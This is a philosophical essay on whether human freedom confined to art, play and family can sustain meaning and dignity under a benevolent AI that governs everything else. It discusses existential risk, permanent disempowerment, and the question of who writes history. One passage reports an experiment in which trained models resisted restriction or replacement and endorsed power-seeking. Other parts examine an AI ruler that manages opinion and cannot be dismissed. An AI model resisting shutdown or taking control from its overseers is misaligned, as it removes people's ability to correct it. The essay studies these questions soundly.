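# Whether freedom confined to art, play and private life can sustain human meaning and dignity

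## What is reserved, and what low stakes means

Political philosophers have long asked how much a good life depends on taking part in public affairs. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have given the question a new form. Suppose a machine far more capable than any person governs the world kindly. It prevents wars, cures diseases and keeps everyone well supplied. People remain free in art, sport, games, worship, love and family, but they no longer decide anything that shapes the course of the world. Is that freedom enough for a meaningful and dignified life?

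Some people doubt that freedom confined to art, play and private life can sustain meaning and dignity. They compare such a world to a sandbox, where people play safely while someone else shapes history. A common reply is that most people who ever lived didn't shape history either, and cared mostly about the things this world would leave them. Judging between these views is hard without knowing exactly what people would keep and in what sense their remaining choices would be small.

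### The arrangement

In the arrangement considered here, a benevolent AI decides all matters of large or lasting consequence: law, security, the economy, medicine, the creation of new kinds of minds, and expansion into space. People decide the rest, which covers art, sport, games, worship, friendship, family and the customs of their own town. Each area left to people is a reserved domain.

The idea has precedents. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) uses a list of scenarios that the physicist Max Tegmark drew up in 2017. The list includes a "benevolent dictator", a superintelligent AI that controls people for their own benefit, and utopias in which people and machines coexist in peace. The arrangement discussed here is closer to the dictatorship because one party makes the final decision on every major matter, though it stays out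 of the reserved domains.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, thinks a superintelligence that could steer everything could still choose not to interfere. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he points out that people live entirely within the laws of physics without those laws coercing anyone's will. A superintelligence could likewise make it one of its aims not to coerce people, and could avoid solving so many problems that they had no challenges left. The analogy is imperfect because a superintelligence, unlike physics, could have opinions about how people should live and could change its mind about what to permit.

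Suppose Ruth directs the theatre in a town of about nine thousand people. She is raising an eight-year-old son, climbs mountains when she can, and sits on the committee that plans the autumn festival. Nobody tells her which plays to put on, what to teach her son about God, or which route to take up a ridge. The committee can move the festival procession or abolish it. But the AI decides what treatment her son gets if he falls ill, and it would refuse if the committee wanted to build a new kind of mind to lead the procession.

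Other cases will be less clear. A parent's religious objection to a treatment, for example, involves family, worship and medicine at once. Where to draw the boundary in such cases is itself a matter of large and lasting consequence, so under the arrangement the AI draws it.

### Stakes for history and stakes for the people involved

The stakes of a choice are how much its outcome matters, measured by size (how much better or worse things go), reach (how many people it affects, and for how long) and reversibility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) grades risks in much the same way, by whether they strike one person, one locality or all of humankind, and by whether the victims can recover. In this scheme, a "terminal" outcome for one person may be death, severe and permanent brain injury, or a lifetime in prison. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013)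 adds wider scopes, covering many generations or nearly all of them, and treats probability as a further variable. Both papers are about losses, but the stakes of a choice also include possible gains.

On Bostrom's grid, an event can be as severe as possible for one person and still have the narrowest scope, so nobody should call a choice low-stakes without saying for whom. How Ruth raises her son makes almost no difference to history, but hardly anything matters more to the two of them, and he has only one childhood. Her choice of a spring play matters little to history or to the people involved, and she can choose better next year. A climb also makes little difference to history, but it may kill her. Conversely, the AI's decision to create a new kind of mind might have enormous consequences for history and make no difference to Ruth's week.

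The arrangement therefore takes away the choices with high stakes for history, but people still make many choices with high stakes for those involved.

But small choices add up. Although one upbringing changes little, all upbringings together shape the next generation's beliefs and loyalties. Either the AI manages their combined effect, in which case families are less free than they appear, or families collectively shape history after all. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project made up of overlapping smaller ones, including artistic traditions and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren. On this view, Ruth's theatre and her interest in her son's life already belong to the project. But Adams also includes the aspiration to a more just and peaceful society, which the AI has largely taken over. In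 any case, contributing to history is less than authoring it. Authorship means knowingly taking part, alone or as a member of a people, in deciding how the large affairs of the world go, so parents who change a civilisation without anyone having decided to change it are not its authors in this sense.

### Redundancy, insulation and subordination

People who dislike the arrangement may have quite different things in mind. Some object that the world would no longer need them. Redundancy is the condition in which a machine could do as well or better whatever a person does. An amateur pianist is redundant as a pianist, since any recording gives her neighbours better Chopin. Yet nobody rules over her playing, and if she gives up a salary to practise and gets nowhere, she bears the loss herself. (Bostrom separates a shallow redundancy, of jobs, from a deep one that extends to leisure.)

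Another complaint is that nothing people do could go seriously wrong or seriously right. People are insulated when someone else limits or repairs the consequences of their choices. An heir is insulated, for example, if a trust fund pays his debts each time one of his restaurants fails. He is not redundant as a friend, because his friends want him in particular, not just anyone who is good company. He is also not subordinate if the money is his by right, though he would be if the trustees could cut him off for marrying the wrong person.

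The trustees' power is an example of subordination, which means that another agent has final power over what a person may decide. Subordination can occur without redundancy or insulation. A physician at a medieval court might have been the only competent doctor within a week's ride, and his patients died of his mistakes. He was neither redundant nor insulated, but the king could forbid him to practise or to leave. The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls exposure to such power "domination" when its holder may use it at will.

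The arrangement combines all three conditions, though unevenly. A machine could stage better plays than Ruth's, but it is much less obvious that one could be a better mother to her son, who wants her. The AI's doctors will mend her leg if she falls, but they cannot give her son a second childhood if she neglects him. Subordination is the most general of the three conditions, because the AI can redraw any of the reserved domains, even if it never does.

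The distinctions matter in practice because a remedy for one condition may leave the others unchanged. If people voted on every large question and obedient machines carried out the result, people would no longer be subordinate, but they would still be redundant. If the AI stopped rescuing climbers, Ruth would be less insulated but just as subordinate.

Still, one condition may cause another. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes an argument by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues that people could lose their influence without any coordinated grab for power, chiefly because machines would outcompete them in almost every social role, including decision-making. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might happen. Institutions, without ill will towards anyone, come to regard human judgement as an expensive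 bottleneck and bypass it. Each time, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to judge for themselves. That makes further delegation look sensible, until people can no longer contest the machines' decisions, although they still vote and hold formal authority. This account is theoretical, and a society that foresaw the process might interrupt it, for instance by paying to maintain skills it did not strictly need.

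Under these conditions, people might lose meaning, purpose or dignity. Meaning is what makes a life significant or worth caring about, as distinct from how pleasant it feels. Ruth may find a month of rehearsals wretched and still not wish it away, while a person kept permanently content by a drug may have a pleasant life with very little meaning. A purpose is a reason to act that comes from something that needs doing or is worth doing. When machines meet every need, people can still have reasons of the second kind, since a play can be worth staging even if nobody would be worse off without it. Dignity is a person's standing as someone to whom others owe respect, together with the self-respect that rests on that standing. Redundancy bears most directly on purpose, and subordination on dignity. It is less clear whether insulation makes a life less meaningful or only safer.

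### Permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe

The answer matters for the study of catastrophic risk because, on some definitions, a permanent loss of human influence is an existential catastrophe even if everyone lives well. The reference page *Existential risk* quotes Bostrom's 2002 definition, under which the outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's 2013 article divides such risks into four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches technological maturity; subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity in good order but later loses its prospects; and flawed realization. The arrangement might fall into this last class, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly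 correct the flaw later, and "dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value is achieved.

One of Bostrom's examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds in which some other crucial ingredient is missing. Authorship of history could be such an ingredient, but only if its absence would remove most of the value that the future could have had. Bostrom says that this class depends on a value judgement, so we can't use the definition to decide whether the arrangement is a catastrophe until we know how much human participation is worth.

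He also gives a reason for caution that does not depend on the answer. If a fully reliable genie offered humanity any future it wished, people might all agree on the one that looked best, and it might still be dismally flawed. While they are unsure what is valuable, they have reason to preserve their ability to recognise value and to change course. An arrangement they could never revise would take away their ability to change course.

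In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more simply, at least on its face, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He lists its possible forms as extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". Ruth's world hardly fits that description, but it might still fit the general definition if potential includes what people could have made of the future themselves.

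Much therefore depends on the word "potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether a definition in terms of prospects should refer to lost potential or lost expected value. The two definitions could give opposite verdicts on the arrangement. If the AI governs much better than people would have, its takeover raises the expected value of the future but ends people's potential to direct that future.

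Nesov treats this kind of outcome as a category of its own, which he calls permanent disempowerment. People survive, perhaps with an excellent quality of life, but hold only a sliver of the available resources and can never grow beyond what that sliver allows. He considers this a likely result of the present course of AI development. He argues that mature superintelligent AIs would have no practical use for people, and so no practical reason to mistreat them. Keeping people in comfort would take few resources, so even a slight concern for human welfare might be enough. Giving them a real share of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach would take far more. A commenter on the post replied that this equilibrium is fragile, because extinction would follow if the AIs valued people even slightly less.

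In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov contrasts disempowerment with a good future, or eutopia, in which people who wish to can grow into far more capable beings with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". A future that let them grow only into "purely ornamental roles" would fall short. He expects superintelligent governance in any future in which humanity persists, including good ones. In the terms used above, he objects mainly to a redundancy that nobody can ever grow out of, rather than to who rules.

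Others deny that this outcome belongs in the same category as extinction. In the discussion under *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, another of Nesov's posts, one commenter called it absurd to group the loss of galaxies that people do not have with the violent death of everyone alive. Another argued that Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes AIs that people have made, so the potential of that life might be fulfilled if those AIs filled the universe with good things and left people the solar system. The second objection is more serious, but it succeeds only if what matters is that someone fulfils the potential, rather than people in particular.

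*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the most exact account of permanent human disempowerment, which it lists as an endpoint separate from extinction and irreversible collapse. Humanity is permanently disempowered when it loses both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining that influence, even if it remains numerous and prosperous. Delegating decisions to machines does not by itself disempower people. They need not supervise every decision, as long as they can in practice challenge decisions and revise the terms on which the machines act.

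Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to separate how much agency humans have at a given time from whether its loss is permanent. H(t), between 0 and 1, stands for effective human agency at time t. Q = 1 − P(E | F) is the probability of avoiding E, a permanent loss of agency, given some hazardous process F. Neither has a calibrated scale or an estimate. If H is close to zero but people can still regain agency, E has not occurred.

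Taken strictly, the arrangement fails this test. Whether to end the AI's rule is a decision with the highest stakes for history, so it too belongs to the AI. A looser version would leave people that one decision by letting them revoke the arrangement at any time. Ruth and her fellow citizens could then dismiss the AI, at least for as long as they still knew how to manage without it.

In January 2026, *Who's in Charge?* examined patterns of disempowerment in the ways people already use language models. It also forecasts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous machines. If such teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what people value, economically and culturally important work will drift too. Culture is supposed to be a reserved domain, but on this forecast the erosion could reach Ruth's theatre without anyone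 making a decision about theatres.

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, reported experiments bearing on whether people could overrule a benevolent AI. They further trained language models on written sets of principles. One set described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, one described an agent subordinate to human authority, and one was a generic code of helpfulness and harmlessness. They then tested whether the models would endorse 779 statements about topics such as acquiring power and accepting oversight, and placed larger models in simulated workplaces where someone meant to restrict or replace them. The models with the virtuous training endorsed more of the attitudes that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, and resisted interference more than the subordinate models did. The subordinate models, however, were more willing to help with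 harmful requests.

Part of the result was built into the design, since the virtuous principles called for autonomy and a sense of self-worth. The scores also don't show how such a system would treat people. Del Pinal and colleagues allow that very capable virtuous AIs might let humans flourish, "perhaps within domains 'suitable' for our capabilities", which is close to the arrangement. They add that people would then not fully control whether they went on flourishing. Their account of flourishing, which they apply to the machines, includes protection against arbitrary intervention and unjustified outside control. If any rational agent needs this protection to flourish, Ruth does too.

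## The objection that reserved freedom is only a sandbox

Suppose the AI promises never to interfere in Ruth's theatre or her family, and keeps the promise for a thousand years. That would calm many fears about arbitrary power, but it wouldn't answer the sandbox objection, because whatever Ruth built would still be confined to her theatre and family.

The objection has three premises:

1. A fully meaningful and dignified life requires a share in the authorship of history.
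2. Under the arrangement, nothing that anyone does in a reserved domain can change history.
3. Nothing inside the reserved domains can replace that share.

Therefore, freedom in the reserved domains is not enough for a fully meaningful and dignified life.

The word "fully" makes the conclusion fairly modest, since a life that isn't fully meaningful could still be good. If premise 1 means that no life can be fully meaningful without a share in history, premise 3 adds nothing. The argument is more interesting if premise 1 means that people need that share unless something else makes up for it. Premise 3 then adds that nothing else can.

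This section describes who makes the objection and the cases they have in mind, then tests premise 2. Later sections test premises 1 and 3.

### Life among the Minds

The Culture, a civilisation of some thirty trillion people in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, is a common example in discussions of fictional utopias. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run its ships and habitats. Nobody has to work, there is no money, and people usually live for 350 to 400 years. *A Political History of the Future* (2018) describes the Culture as a society that wants for nothing but is defined by a need for meaning, and that is radically free although AIs govern it.

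Banks acknowledged the difficulty himself in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). Human labour in the Culture is indistinguishable from play, and people aboard a starship, which runs well without them, have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He thought people hate feeling useless as well as exploited. His remedy is Contact, the branch of the Culture that meets less advanced civilisations and often interferes in their history. Only a small minority serve in it, but its good works let everyone else feel "vicariously useful".

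Ruth would not have even this remedy, because expansion into space is reserved for the AI. She could take pride in its good works only as people take pride in a decent government they had no part in choosing. Even in the Culture, people often have little to do with the main events. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* quotes the critic David Pattie, who observes that in *Excession* the Minds play out the main plot over the humans' heads.

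Horza, a shape-changer, makes the case against the Culture in *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel. He fights for its enemies, the Idirans, although they are religious zealots who believe their own species superior to his. According to *World Simulations*, an essay on Banks's novels, Horza thinks the Culture's freedom hides a kind of slavery, because the machines gave it and can take it back. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), thinks Horza really wants a culture that can give life a deeper meaning. The Idirans at least take their war seriously, while the Culture sends out ships with names like *What Are the Civilian Applications?* A guarantee of freedom that the machines could never revoke would go a long way towards meeting the complaint about subordination, but it would do nothing about the lack of seriousness.

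Heath also argues for something like premise 3. Work gives most people their main sense of meaning and achievement. When machines do all the work, everything left to people becomes a hobby, and a hobby can't give meaning to a life because it is optional: "You could just stop doing it, and nothing would change".

This confuses being optional with being inconsequential. Nobody has to marry, but when a husband stops coming home, the consequences are serious. Perhaps little would change if Ruth gave up climbing, but if she gave up her son, he would suffer terribly, whatever the Minds did to console him. Heath's argument is strongest against pastimes that matter only to the person who pursues them, but much in the reserved domains matters to other people too.

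### Yudkowsky's complaint against the Minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this complaint further in *Amputation of Destiny*. He grants that the Culture has very complicated games, but says they are not "things with enduring consequences, woven into the story of your life". He also finds life there too easy, but thinks the Culture's main problem is the Minds.

Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Aslan musters his armies before four children arrive in Narnia, and he defeats the witch himself, so the children only seem to help. Yudkowsky says that "this story has an extra lion". He thinks the Culture has the same fault, because the Minds have taken the part that its people might have played.

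He then asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer the Culture's wealth, health and freedom without any Minds to take over the role of main character. An imaginary opponent protests that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the rest, and Yudkowsky answers that the Minds are then a necessary evil. The thought experiment can show no more than that, and a necessary evil may be well worth accepting, as surgery often is. One commenter on the essay argued that people do need the Minds, because people seeking glory have repeatedly brought down civilisations and only something like a Mind could stop them.

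Yudkowsky doesn't think Contact's good works solve the problem either. Rescue work ends when nobody is left to rescue, and the Minds could do it faster and better anyway. He writes that the humans "need to be needed", but the Minds don't need them. Giving them "cute little roles" that any Mind could fill better won't satisfy that need.

Much of this is a complaint about being redundant, which the reserved domains partly address, since Ruth's son needs her in particular. But Yudkowsky also wants people to have a destiny to make for themselves. That is closer to shaping history, and a parent doesn't get it from being needed at home.

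He opposes an early decision, on behalf of everyone now alive, to give the leading role to greater minds. This is one reason he wants the first superintelligence to have no experiences of its own, so that it would be a very powerful process and not a new character. He does not rule out ever creating minds greater than human ones, or argue for keeping them in chains. He expects people to grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace makes for a good life, and thinks it a defect of the Culture that its citizens seem no cleverer at four hundred. People born later might be Minds from the start, or might have emotions that spared them from feeling overshadowed.

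On this view, the arrangement might be acceptable as a kind of childhood that humanity could outgrow. Nesov's complaint about "purely ornamental roles" is similar. Another commenter doubted that growing up would help, because among billions of people, someone will want to become a Mind at once, and the first to do so could make everyone else's efforts as superfluous as a machine would.

### The worry outside fiction

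The fear of a comfortable world with no great tasks left is older than AI. The philosopher Alexandre Kojève and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama both wrote about it in connection with the end of history. It now troubles some people who think hard about AI. They may consider extinction fairly unlikely and still struggle to picture a good life once machines write and explain better than anyone, friends have little practical use for each other, and a skill that took twenty years to learn is worth nothing to anyone else.

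One reply to the sandbox objection is that a world like a theme park, full of delights, would still be better than the present one with all its sorrows. A mother whose child has leukaemia would surely agree. This is compatible with the objection, because life in the theme park could be far better than most lives today and still lack something that a fully meaningful life would have. The reply is a stronger argument against people who say they would rather humanity died suddenly than lived on without being useful. Premises 1 to 3 don't support that preference, because they don't establish how good a less than fully meaningful life might be.

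A recent version of the worry is mainly political. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested, with much hesitation, that in one possible future economy AI systems might distribute resources to people based on what the systems think it makes sense to reward. In *All Watched Over* (2026), an AI safety researcher replies that this would make the AIs parents and the people their children, and that such a parent looks rather like a benevolent dictator. The researcher argues that a model's personality, however good, can't substitute for the democratic process.

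Someone could accept all of this and still reject premise 1. People may have a right to govern themselves even if their lives would be fully meaningful without self-government, just as adults have a right to manage their own money even if a trustee would manage it better and leave them happier.

### One person's authorship and a people's

Premise 1 could mean that a person needs to make decisions that alter the course of history, as some generals and lawgivers have done. It could also mean that she needs only to belong to a people that decides its course together, even if her own contribution makes no detectable difference. Nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail the first requirement, which is why opponents reply that most people never shaped history anyway.

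Suppose the AI builds a model town, inhabited by real people, for Tomasz, who has always wanted to govern. As mayor he sets the taxes, settles quarrels and decides where the bridge goes, but the AI refills the treasury whenever he empties it, and nothing he does affects anyone outside the town. An ordinary small-town mayor may affect history no more than Tomasz does, but unlike Tomasz and his neighbours, he and his neighbours belong to a country that decides on its own laws and wars. Human officials in the Culture have even less power than Tomasz. As Banks describes it, they usually serve in rotation and act more as liaison officers than as executives, while a machine carries out the decisions.

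Another man spends his life in a simulation in which he is Napoleon. He wins at Austerlitz, gives half a continent new laws and loses an army in Russia. He has the full experience of shaping history, but no actual person lives under a different law because of him. Banks's Culture diverts its megalomaniacs into such games, some so absorbing that a player can forget the real world exists. If this experience were enough to satisfy premise 1, the premise would require only a feeling, which the AI could give everyone.

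The case is less simple if the simulated soldiers are conscious. One commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* proposed simulations full of real digital people, whose admiration for the hero would be genuine. The simulated Napoleon would then shape a history, though a small one, and thousands would suffer at Borodino on his orders. It is hard to see why a benevolent AI would permit this, and even if it did, the AI would have decided that this world should exist.

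Marta, by contrast, lives in a present-day democracy and has voted in every national election for sixty years. Her ballot never decided a result. If we count only what each of them personally changed, she did less than Tomasz, who got his bridge. Yet she knowingly took part with millions of others in choosing who would govern her country, and their combined votes decided the outcome. By the objection's own standard, Marta has what Ruth lacks. So the authorship in premise 1 must belong to a people as a whole, and each person's share in it can be tiny.

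Read this way, the premise is more plausible and easier to satisfy. Any citizen of the Culture may propose a ballot on any issue, and everyone affected has a vote, so the levers of power are, in Banks's words, "extremely widely distributed, and very short". Marta has little individual power too, so if the Culture's ballots really decide things, its citizens are authors of history as much as she is. But according to the encyclopedia article *The Culture*, characters in many of the novels wonder how much of this democracy is a sham that the Minds quietly influence.

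A citizen of a sham democracy might have the same debates and cast the same votes as Marta, and feel just as proud on election day. The only difference would be whether the votes, taken together, decided anything. Some people will doubt that the meaning of a life could depend on a fact that nobody living it could notice. Others will point out that a man whose wife secretly despises him has also lost something important, even if he never finds out.

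### Whether culture can change history from inside the sandbox

Premise 2 seems to follow from the definition of the arrangement. But the AI must make its large decisions by some standard, and a benevolent AI would presumably consider what people value. Their values depend on the plays they see, the arguments they have and how their parents raised them.

Imagine the AI is considering whether to mine Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter, for a project that would make everyone slightly better off. It finds that few people care about untouched places, and schedules the mining to begin in two hundred years. Ruth then stages a play about the last wild valley on Earth. Other towns put it on, songwriters and preachers take up its theme, and parents who grew up with the songs teach their children to leave some places alone. By the time the machines are ready, the plays, songs, sermons and lessons at home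 have changed people's views so much that most would hate to see Europa spoiled, so the AI cancels the project.

The AI could prevent this by freezing human values as they were when it took charge, or by filtering out changes it disliked. But then it would no longer serve living people. A machine that had frozen the values of Europe's rulers in 1700 might still be protecting the slave trade today. Premise 2 is therefore false if the AI serves the values that living people hold, because culture can then change history. If the AI ignores those values, the premise may be true, but the AI is not the benevolent ruler that the arrangement assumed.

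Between these two cases, a sensible AI might accept most changes in values but resist a growing taste for cruelty, so culture would steer history within limits. Or it might follow coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. He says this avoids filling in answers to moral questions that nobody has yet settled. Ruth's play could then matter more or less depending on whether people who start with different values would agree on reflection. If they would, her play can only help people reach sooner a conclusion the AI has already drawn, but if they wouldn't, it might change the conclusion. Supporters would add that the proposal serves living people better than their passing opinions do, so an AI that sometimes overrides those opinions need not be unkind.

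The dilemma also assumes that values would keep changing, and Heath gives a reason to expect this. A society's culture normally has to fit its practical needs. For example, people under constant military threat honour martial virtues, and an industrial society with strict working hours prizes punctuality. Once technology meets those needs, they no longer constrain the culture, and the cultures that spread are the ones people find most appealing. Heath's argument is an interpretation of Banks's novels that draws on some general sociology, and Banks himself imagined a more stable future. His Culture settled into a rough steady state thousands of years before the stories begin, though it still has long cycles of fashion.

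Child-rearing might have more influence than art. A commenter on Heath's essay argued that a liberal society with few children would eventually give way to groups like the Amish, who have many. Another replied that such groups would take over only if their children didn't adopt the majority's ways. On either view, the values the AI served a few centuries later would depend partly on what happened in families, unless the AI managed families too.

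An objector may grant all this but reply that authorship requires knowing what one is bringing about. Ruth didn't write her play to save Europa, and she died long before anyone cancelled the mining. Heath's comparison of some successful ideas to chain letters, which spread because they are good at getting people to pass them on, strengthens the objection. If values change in that way, people collectively alter history without anyone steering it.

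But people could learn how the AI makes its decisions. Some would then write plays to save Europa, and others would hold debates and raise money for the miners' side. None of this would break the rules, because the arrangement leaves art and argument to people. If the AI followed the result, people would be deciding Europa's fate knowingly and together, much as Marta and her fellow citizens choose a government.

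Yet under the arrangement, decisions of this size belong to the AI. The AI could let the campaigns settle the question, which would give people back a share in deciding the course of history. Or it could treat any campaign likely to succeed as too consequential to leave to people, which would shrink the reserved domains wherever they began to matter.

A harder rejoinder is that the AI itself shapes the culture. *All Watched Over* predicts that AI will "radically change what we value" in ways that are hard to foresee, and an AI that ruled the world would have more influence still. It would answer children's questions, decide what was scarce or plentiful, and recommend Ruth's play to other towns or fail to mention it. If the AI forms people's values and then obeys them, the influence people seem to have on history may be mostly the AI's.

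We don't usually conclude that a grown woman's choices are really her mother's, even though her mother helped form her values. But a child has other influences and usually outlives her parents, whereas a single AI would influence everyone indefinitely. It could also foresee far more. If it can tell that recommending Ruth's play will save Europa and that keeping quiet will doom it, it can't avoid choosing between those futures, however neutral it tries to be. *All Watched Over* argues that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. Several AIs with different outlooks might leave people's values more their own, but that would be a different arrangement from the one considered here, which has a single ruler.

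So premise 2 is false, at least if the AI takes living people's values seriously. The objector can use a weaker premise instead, that nothing in a reserved domain gives people a share in large decisions that they know about and can depend on. This is true if the AI keeps its standards secret, manages public opinion or forbids the campaigns that would succeed. It is false if people can see how their values affect what the AI does and can check that the AI did not simply instil those values. Ruth's great-grandchildren would need to know both before they could say that they had saved Europa.

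## Private freedom without a share in public affairs

If premise 1 is a claim about peoples, it requires only the share in history that Marta had as a voter. What would she and her neighbours lose if they kept their homes, churches and theatres while someone competent and kind ran the country for them? Political thinkers have asked versions of this question since the French Revolution, but about kings and bureaucracies rather than machines.

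### Constant on trading power for happiness

In February 1819 Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-born writer active in French liberal politics, gave a lecture in Paris titled *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*. Levy (2019), in *Two Hundred Years of the Liberty of the Moderns*, counts it among the most significant statements of liberal principles. Constant described citizens of the ancient republics who met in the public square to debate war and peace, vote on laws and judge their magistrates, but whose private lives were almost entirely under the city's control. In Sparta a musician couldn't add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates, and a young husband couldn't freely visit his bride. Even Athens, which allowed far more private freedom, could banish a citizen by vote without convicting him of anything. Modern people, he argued, choose their own religion, trade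 and company, but each has so small a share in government that it is nearly imaginary.

Constant thought the change was permanent. Modern states are too large for anyone to see his own influence on them. Without slaves to do the work, citizens no longer have the leisure that let 20,000 Athenians spend their days discussing politics. Commerce also keeps people busy and makes them want to run their own affairs. When the ancients gave up private independence for political rights, they "sacrificed less to obtain more", whereas modern people making the same trade would give up more to obtain less. He blamed many of the Revolution's evils on leaders who had learned from Rousseau and the abbé de Mably to demand this sacrifice from a modern nation.

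So far Constant sounds like a defender of the arrangement, but one of his explanations would no longer hold, because machines would do the work that slaves did in Athens. Ruth would have as much leisure as an Athenian citizen and no business to distract her, so she might well want a larger part in politics than Constant's merchants did.

Constant also warned that people absorbed in private life could give up their share of political power too easily. Rulers would encourage them to do so by promising to make them happy. He argued that rulers should confine themselves to being just and let people see to their own happiness.

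One of Constant's two reasons was that only political liberty guarantees private pleasures, so people who give it up put those pleasures at risk. He compared elected representatives to the stewards whom rich men hire. A sensible owner lets his steward manage the estate but checks the accounts and keeps the right to dismiss him. Under the strict form of the arrangement, Ruth can't dismiss the AI that acts as her steward. A revocable form would come much closer to what Constant wanted, provided that people watched the AI and understood what they saw.

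This argument is about the risk that a ruler will take private freedom away, so it weakens as the ruler becomes more trustworthy. Assuming a perfectly benevolent AI removes that risk from the argument, but the people living under the AI couldn't simply assume it was benevolent.

Constant's other reason holds even under this assumption. He doubted that happiness was the only human aim, since anybody could be happy by wanting less and feeling less. He thought people are also meant to develop their faculties, and that political liberty is the most powerful means of doing so because it involves every citizen in considering the most important interests of all. His evidence was recent French elections, in which he saw farmers and tradesmen grow into their new responsibilities. This evidence is weak because Constant was a campaigner praising voters who agreed with him, and the law at the time gave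 the vote to only about a hundred thousand well-off men in a country of some thirty million. The claim could still be true, and economists have since looked for a link between voting rights and happiness in Switzerland.

But if political liberty is valuable as an education, other things might educate people as well. Ruth learns patience and judgement from holding together a cast of quarrelling amateurs. She doesn't learn how to weigh the interests of millions of people she will never meet, knowing that she shares responsibility for the result. She can imagine those people when she works on a play, but the work doesn't make her answerable to them.

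### Tocqueville on small freedoms and great ones

In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who had travelled in the United States, feared a kind of oppression that had no name yet. He compared it with the rule of the Roman emperors, whose power was immense and often violent but fell mainly on a few people and left most of social life alone. A despotism over a democratic people, he thought, would be milder but reach much further, and would "degrade men without tormenting them".

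Tocqueville expected its rulers to be guardians rather than tyrants. They would provide security, supply people's needs, arrange their pleasures, direct their industry and divide their inheritances. He said their power would resemble a parent's if they aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but they would try to keep people in permanent childhood. Each person would live for his children and friends and be a stranger to the fate of everyone else.

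Much of this fits the arrangement, and Ruth's neighbours could easily come to care about nobody outside their own families. But Tocqueville's guardians also covered society with small, detailed rules, whereas the AI leaves small matters alone. This difference is important because Tocqueville thought petty control did the most damage. People only occasionally have to obey in great matters, and few bear the burden, but petty obedience frustrates everyone every day until they give up exercising their will. He was inclined to think freedom less necessary in great things than in little ones, if people could be secure in one kind of freedom without having the other.

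Many of Tocqueville's contemporaries hoped to combine central control with liberty by electing their rulers. He agreed that this was much better than having an unaccountable master, partly because a citizen who obeys an elected government can imagine that he is obeying himself. But he thought people who had lost the habit of managing their own affairs would choose their rulers badly, and that voting once every few years wouldn't restore the abilities they had lost through daily dependence. He called a constitution that was republican at the head and monarchical everywhere else a "short-lived monster".

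Tocqueville's preference for freedom in small things supports an arrangement in which a monarch rules the state while towns and households govern themselves. This reverses the constitution he called a monster, which was republican at the head and monarchical everywhere else. He argued that people who lose the habit of governing themselves choose their rulers badly, but that doesn't obviously count against this arrangement, because people who run their own daily lives keep the habit.

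But they may not stay in practice for long. Suppose Ruth has an AI assistant that drafts her rehearsal schedule, tells her how to calm two jealous actors and suggests when to talk to her son about death. It never gives her orders, and its advice is nearly always good. After ten years she asks it about everything. Tocqueville imagined that a government would need endless regulations to spare people the trouble of thinking, but a sufficiently helpful adviser could do it without any. If the arrangement were revocable, people like Ruth would have to decide whether to revoke it, and Tocqueville thought dependent people unfit for such rare and important choices.

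He also required that people be secure in their small freedoms. To protect them, he recommended local assemblies of private citizens, voluntary associations, a free press and independent courts. Some of these train people in public business, but they also resist the government. An association that defends its own rights against the government protects everyone's liberty. Ruth's festival committee could train people about as well as a county assembly could, but it couldn't resist the AI, which would keep any such power for itself. The small freedoms would depend entirely on the AI's continued goodwill, which is domination in Pettit's sense.

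Tocqueville argued from what he had seen in America and France, and he had no measure of how much capacity for self-government people lose when the state looks after them. Modern welfare states do many of the things on his list, and their citizens still strike, sue ministries and vote governments out. This suggests being looked after doesn't by itself make people incapable of self-government. But these citizens still control the state that looks after them, so their example is weaker evidence about people who don't.

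### Art, love and play after history

Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher, lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. After the war he worked in the French economics ministry, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève (1902—1968)* describes him as a leading architect of the European Economic Community. On his reading of Hegel, people make history by fighting for recognition and by transforming nature through work. History ends once a universal state recognises everyone equally and people have mastered nature. Kojève thought history had ended in principle with Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806, and that later wars and revolutions only spread the result.

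In a 1946 note in *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, Kojève described life after the end of history, which he did not consider a catastrophe. Wars and bloody revolutions would stop, and so would philosophy, since people who no longer changed would have no reason to revise their principles. "Man properly so-called", by which he meant the being who acts against the world as he finds it, would disappear. Human beings would live on as animals in harmony with nature, and could keep art, love, play and everything else that made them happy. His list closely matches the reserved domains.

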